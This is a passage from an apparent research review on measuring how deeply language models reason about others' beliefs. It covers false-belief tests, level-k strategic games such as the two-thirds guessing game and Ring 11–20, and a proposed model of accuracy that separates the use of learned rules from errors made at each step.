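The logic also predicts that a nested statement too deep for the agent leaves its knowledge of plain facts intact. GPT-4's high score on the factual statements in MoToMQA does not test this prediction, because the prediction is about nested announcements and those stories tested nested questions. A better test would ask about the same plain fact before and after a character's remark, using increasingly complicated remarks.

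### How much follows from the statistics of language?

If a model can learn a formula for the muddy children from text, it might also learn some of its answers about false beliefs from how people write about them. Trott, Taylor and colleagues tested this in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), using 41 open-weight models from five families. In each of their 192 short passages, one character puts an object somewhere and another moves it while the first is either present or absent. The passage ends with an unfinished sentence such as "John thinks the book is in the …", and the researchers compared the probabilities that each model assigned to the two locations.

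In 14 of the 41 models (34%), those probabilities depended reliably on whether the character had seen the move. The best models were right 74.5% of the time and the average model 56.4%, compared with 50% by chance. Accuracy was about eight percentage points higher for each tenfold increase in model size, although the best-performing member of one family had 13 billion parameters and the 32-billion-parameter version did worse. The 613 people who took the same test were right about 82.7% of the time.

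Trott and colleagues also tried to predict people's answers from each model's probabilities. For all 41 models, adding whether the character had seen the move improved the prediction. The statistics of language, as far as these models capture them, therefore account for some, but not all, of people's sensitivity to false beliefs. The sample leaves out the leading closed models, which would probably score higher. But their scores would be harder to interpret, because their developers publish little about the training that follows the initial learning from text.

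The wording of the final sentence had a separate effect. Both people and models favoured the object's original location more after "John thinks the book is in the …" than after "John looks for the book in the …". Writers often use "thinks" for a doubtful or wrong belief, so the word may hint that John is mistaken. The effect in people was near the middle of the models' range, so language statistics could account for all of it.

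On any test in which most of the beliefs are false, a respondent that treats "thinks" as a sign of error will get extra answers right without working out who saw what. Testers can look for this bias by including true beliefs at every order and asking some questions about where a character will look. Nested questions usually repeat the verb at each layer, so the bias might grow with every "thinks", but Trott and colleagues did not test this.

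### Depth in strategic games

Economists have their own measure of depth, based on games where the best move depends on what others will do. In one, each player chooses a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A level-0 player does not think about the others, and researchers usually assume they choose 50. A level-1 player expects the others to choose 50 and so chooses 33, and a level-2 player expects 33 and chooses 22. In general, a level-k player chooses 50 × (2/3)ᵏ.

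These levels don't quite match the order of a question. A level-1 player has a belief about what others will do but none about their beliefs. A level-2 player thinks the others think everyone will guess 50, which is one layer. Level k therefore involves k − 1 layers of other people's beliefs, if the player really reasons this way.

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, cites a study in which leading models guessed about 18 and people about 37, but does not give the multiplier used. These guesses put the models at about level 2.5 and people at about 0.7 if the multiplier was two-thirds, or at levels 1.5 and 0.4 if it was one-half.

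Even with the right multiplier, a guess does not measure how deeply a player can reason, because it also depends on what the player expects of other players. If the others average 37, the best guess is about 25, and even a player who could follow any number of layers would choose it if they knew how people play.

The two-player version is worse as a measure. The target is two-thirds of the average of the two numbers, and the lower number is always closer to it, so no guess can do better than zero. A player who notices this needs no further reasoning. *Approximating Human Strategic Reasoning with LLM-Enhanced Recursive Reasoners Leveraging Multi-agent Hypergames* (2025) uses this version and converts guesses into levels with a formula like the one above. Under that formula, no finite level reaches zero, so guessing zero, the simplest solution, would count as infinitely deep reasoning.

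Teo tested Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and argues that they retrieve a level instead of computing one. The level depended mainly on model size. In a repeated game where players contribute to a common pot, people gave less as the rounds went on, but the models did not. The models cooperated more when the game had no fixed end, yet they kept contributing in a final round that was clearly marked in the prompt. This suggests that they recognised the type of game without working backwards from its end. The conclusion may hold only for Qwen 2.5, since Teo also cites a benchmark of 25 models that did stop cooperating in the last round.

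In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, Zhang and Sarkar (2026) designed games in which each level leads to a different move. In some earlier games, different levels can lead to the same move. For example, if two players divide a pool of items and a level-0 player claims some of them, a level-1 player claims the rest, and a level-2 player claims the same items as the level-0 player.

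In a new game, Ring 11–20, five players sit in a circle and each asks for a sum of up to 20. A player gets a bonus of 10 for asking for exactly 3 less than the neighbour on the left, and a bonus of 3 for asking for exactly 7 more than the neighbour on the right. The best move usually falls by 3 at each level but sometimes jumps up by 7, so a model that always subtracts the same number will get some levels wrong.

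| Level | Two-thirds game | Ring 11–20 | Layers of others' beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 20 | none |
| 1 | 33.3 | 17 | 0 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 14 | 1 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 11 | 2 |
| 4 | 9.9 | 18 | 3 |
| 5 | 6.6 | 15 | 4 |

Zhang and Sarkar tested four models, with reasoning turned on where possible, in this game and three others. When the prompt described the opponent's level, the models reasoned accurately up to level ten. This supports the logic's prediction that answers should depend on what a player knows about the others' depth. The exception is level ten of the ring sequence, where the correct answer returns to 20, so a model that ignored its neighbours and asked for the maximum would also be right.

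The models did much worse when they had to infer the opponent's level from 30 earlier moves, even though some sets of moves had little enough noise to make this possible. Their individual reasoning steps were usually correct, but they took the wrong number of them. A bound on nesting would not produce this pattern, because the same models could take more steps when the prompt told them how many were needed.

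### Do stories, puzzles and games agree?

The three kinds of test give very different depths. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has a measured depth of one in HopToM's stories when it answers directly, but it was one of the models that Zhang and Sarkar tested up to level ten. GPT-5 solved puzzles that would take a depth of nine and failed many that would take two. No model took all three kinds of test under the same conditions, so some of the disagreement comes from differences in thinking time. But the disagreement is too large and irregular to treat the results as rough measurements of the same quantity.

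An extra level of nesting also adds different work in different tests. In a game, the model repeats the same calculation with a new number, and it can write down each result. In a full-order story, the model has to track another event and work out who noticed it. In a symmetric puzzle, an extra round may only put a larger number in a formula.

In both stories and games, models do better when they don't have to work out what each character knows or how deeply the opponent reasons. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 followed the nesting well when they worked from written records of who knew what. Zhang and Sarkar's models handled high levels when the prompt stated the opponent's level. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to lie in inferring what others know from indirect evidence, before any deep nesting begins. The puzzles fit this explanation less well, because the prompt states who can see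 whom and the models still fail.

### Using the logic to measure tasks

Although the logic is a poor theory of language models, it describes the tasks well. It specifies how much depth a puzzle requires of someone who works through the possible worlds, and which answers are correct when the characters have limited depth. It also helped expose the conflict in GPT-5's results, because accuracy scores alone would not show that the harder puzzles needed less depth.

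The depth a puzzle requires always depends on the method used to solve it. A puzzle that takes a depth of nine to solve by eliminating worlds doesn't really require that depth if someone can solve it with a depth of zero. For each puzzle, a tester should therefore publish both the depth needed to solve it by eliminating worlds and the simplest known rule that also gives the right answer.

A better model of the respondent would have to include at least the chance of using a learned rule and the chance of making a mistake at each step. A simple version is

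P(correct) = s × r + (1 − s) × (1 − e)ⁿ

where s is the probability that the language model uses the rule, r is 1 if the rule gives the right answer and 0 if it does not, e is the chance of an error at each step, and n is the number of steps without the rule. The formula ignores lucky guesses. On symmetric puzzles, a model that always uses a correct rule is always right, however many rounds there are. On uneven puzzles, suppose that working out the answer takes 30 steps and each has a 2% chance of error. A model that never uses the rule will be right 55% of the time, and one that wrongly applies it to half the puzzles will be right only 27% of the time.

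A tester could estimate s by comparing puzzles of equal length for which the rule does and does not work, and e by lengthening puzzles for which no known rule works. Both s and e would have to depend on the wording and on how the tester runs the model. The formula would also need a limit on n. The number of network layers would set this limit when the model answers directly, and the length of its written reasoning would set it when the model reasons in writing first. Most of the steps would concern ordinary facts, such as who was in the room, so a model could fail a first-order question in a long story and still follow four levels of nested belief in a short one.

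To count as an explanation, the rule would also have to exist inside the model in some form. Budding, following the philosopher Martin Davies, distinguishes conforming to a rule from having tacit knowledge of it. A system has tacit knowledge of a rule when a single internal structure corresponds to the rule and causes all the answers it covers, even though no one wrote the rule into the system. Researchers can test for such a structure by changing it. Budding describes an experiment in which researchers edited a model's internal record to place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin, and the model then mentioned passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way to the tower. For the muddy children, researchers could change the model's internal count of marked foreheads from nine to eight. If the model relies on the formula, it should then predict that the marked agents will speak up one round earlier in every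 version of the story.
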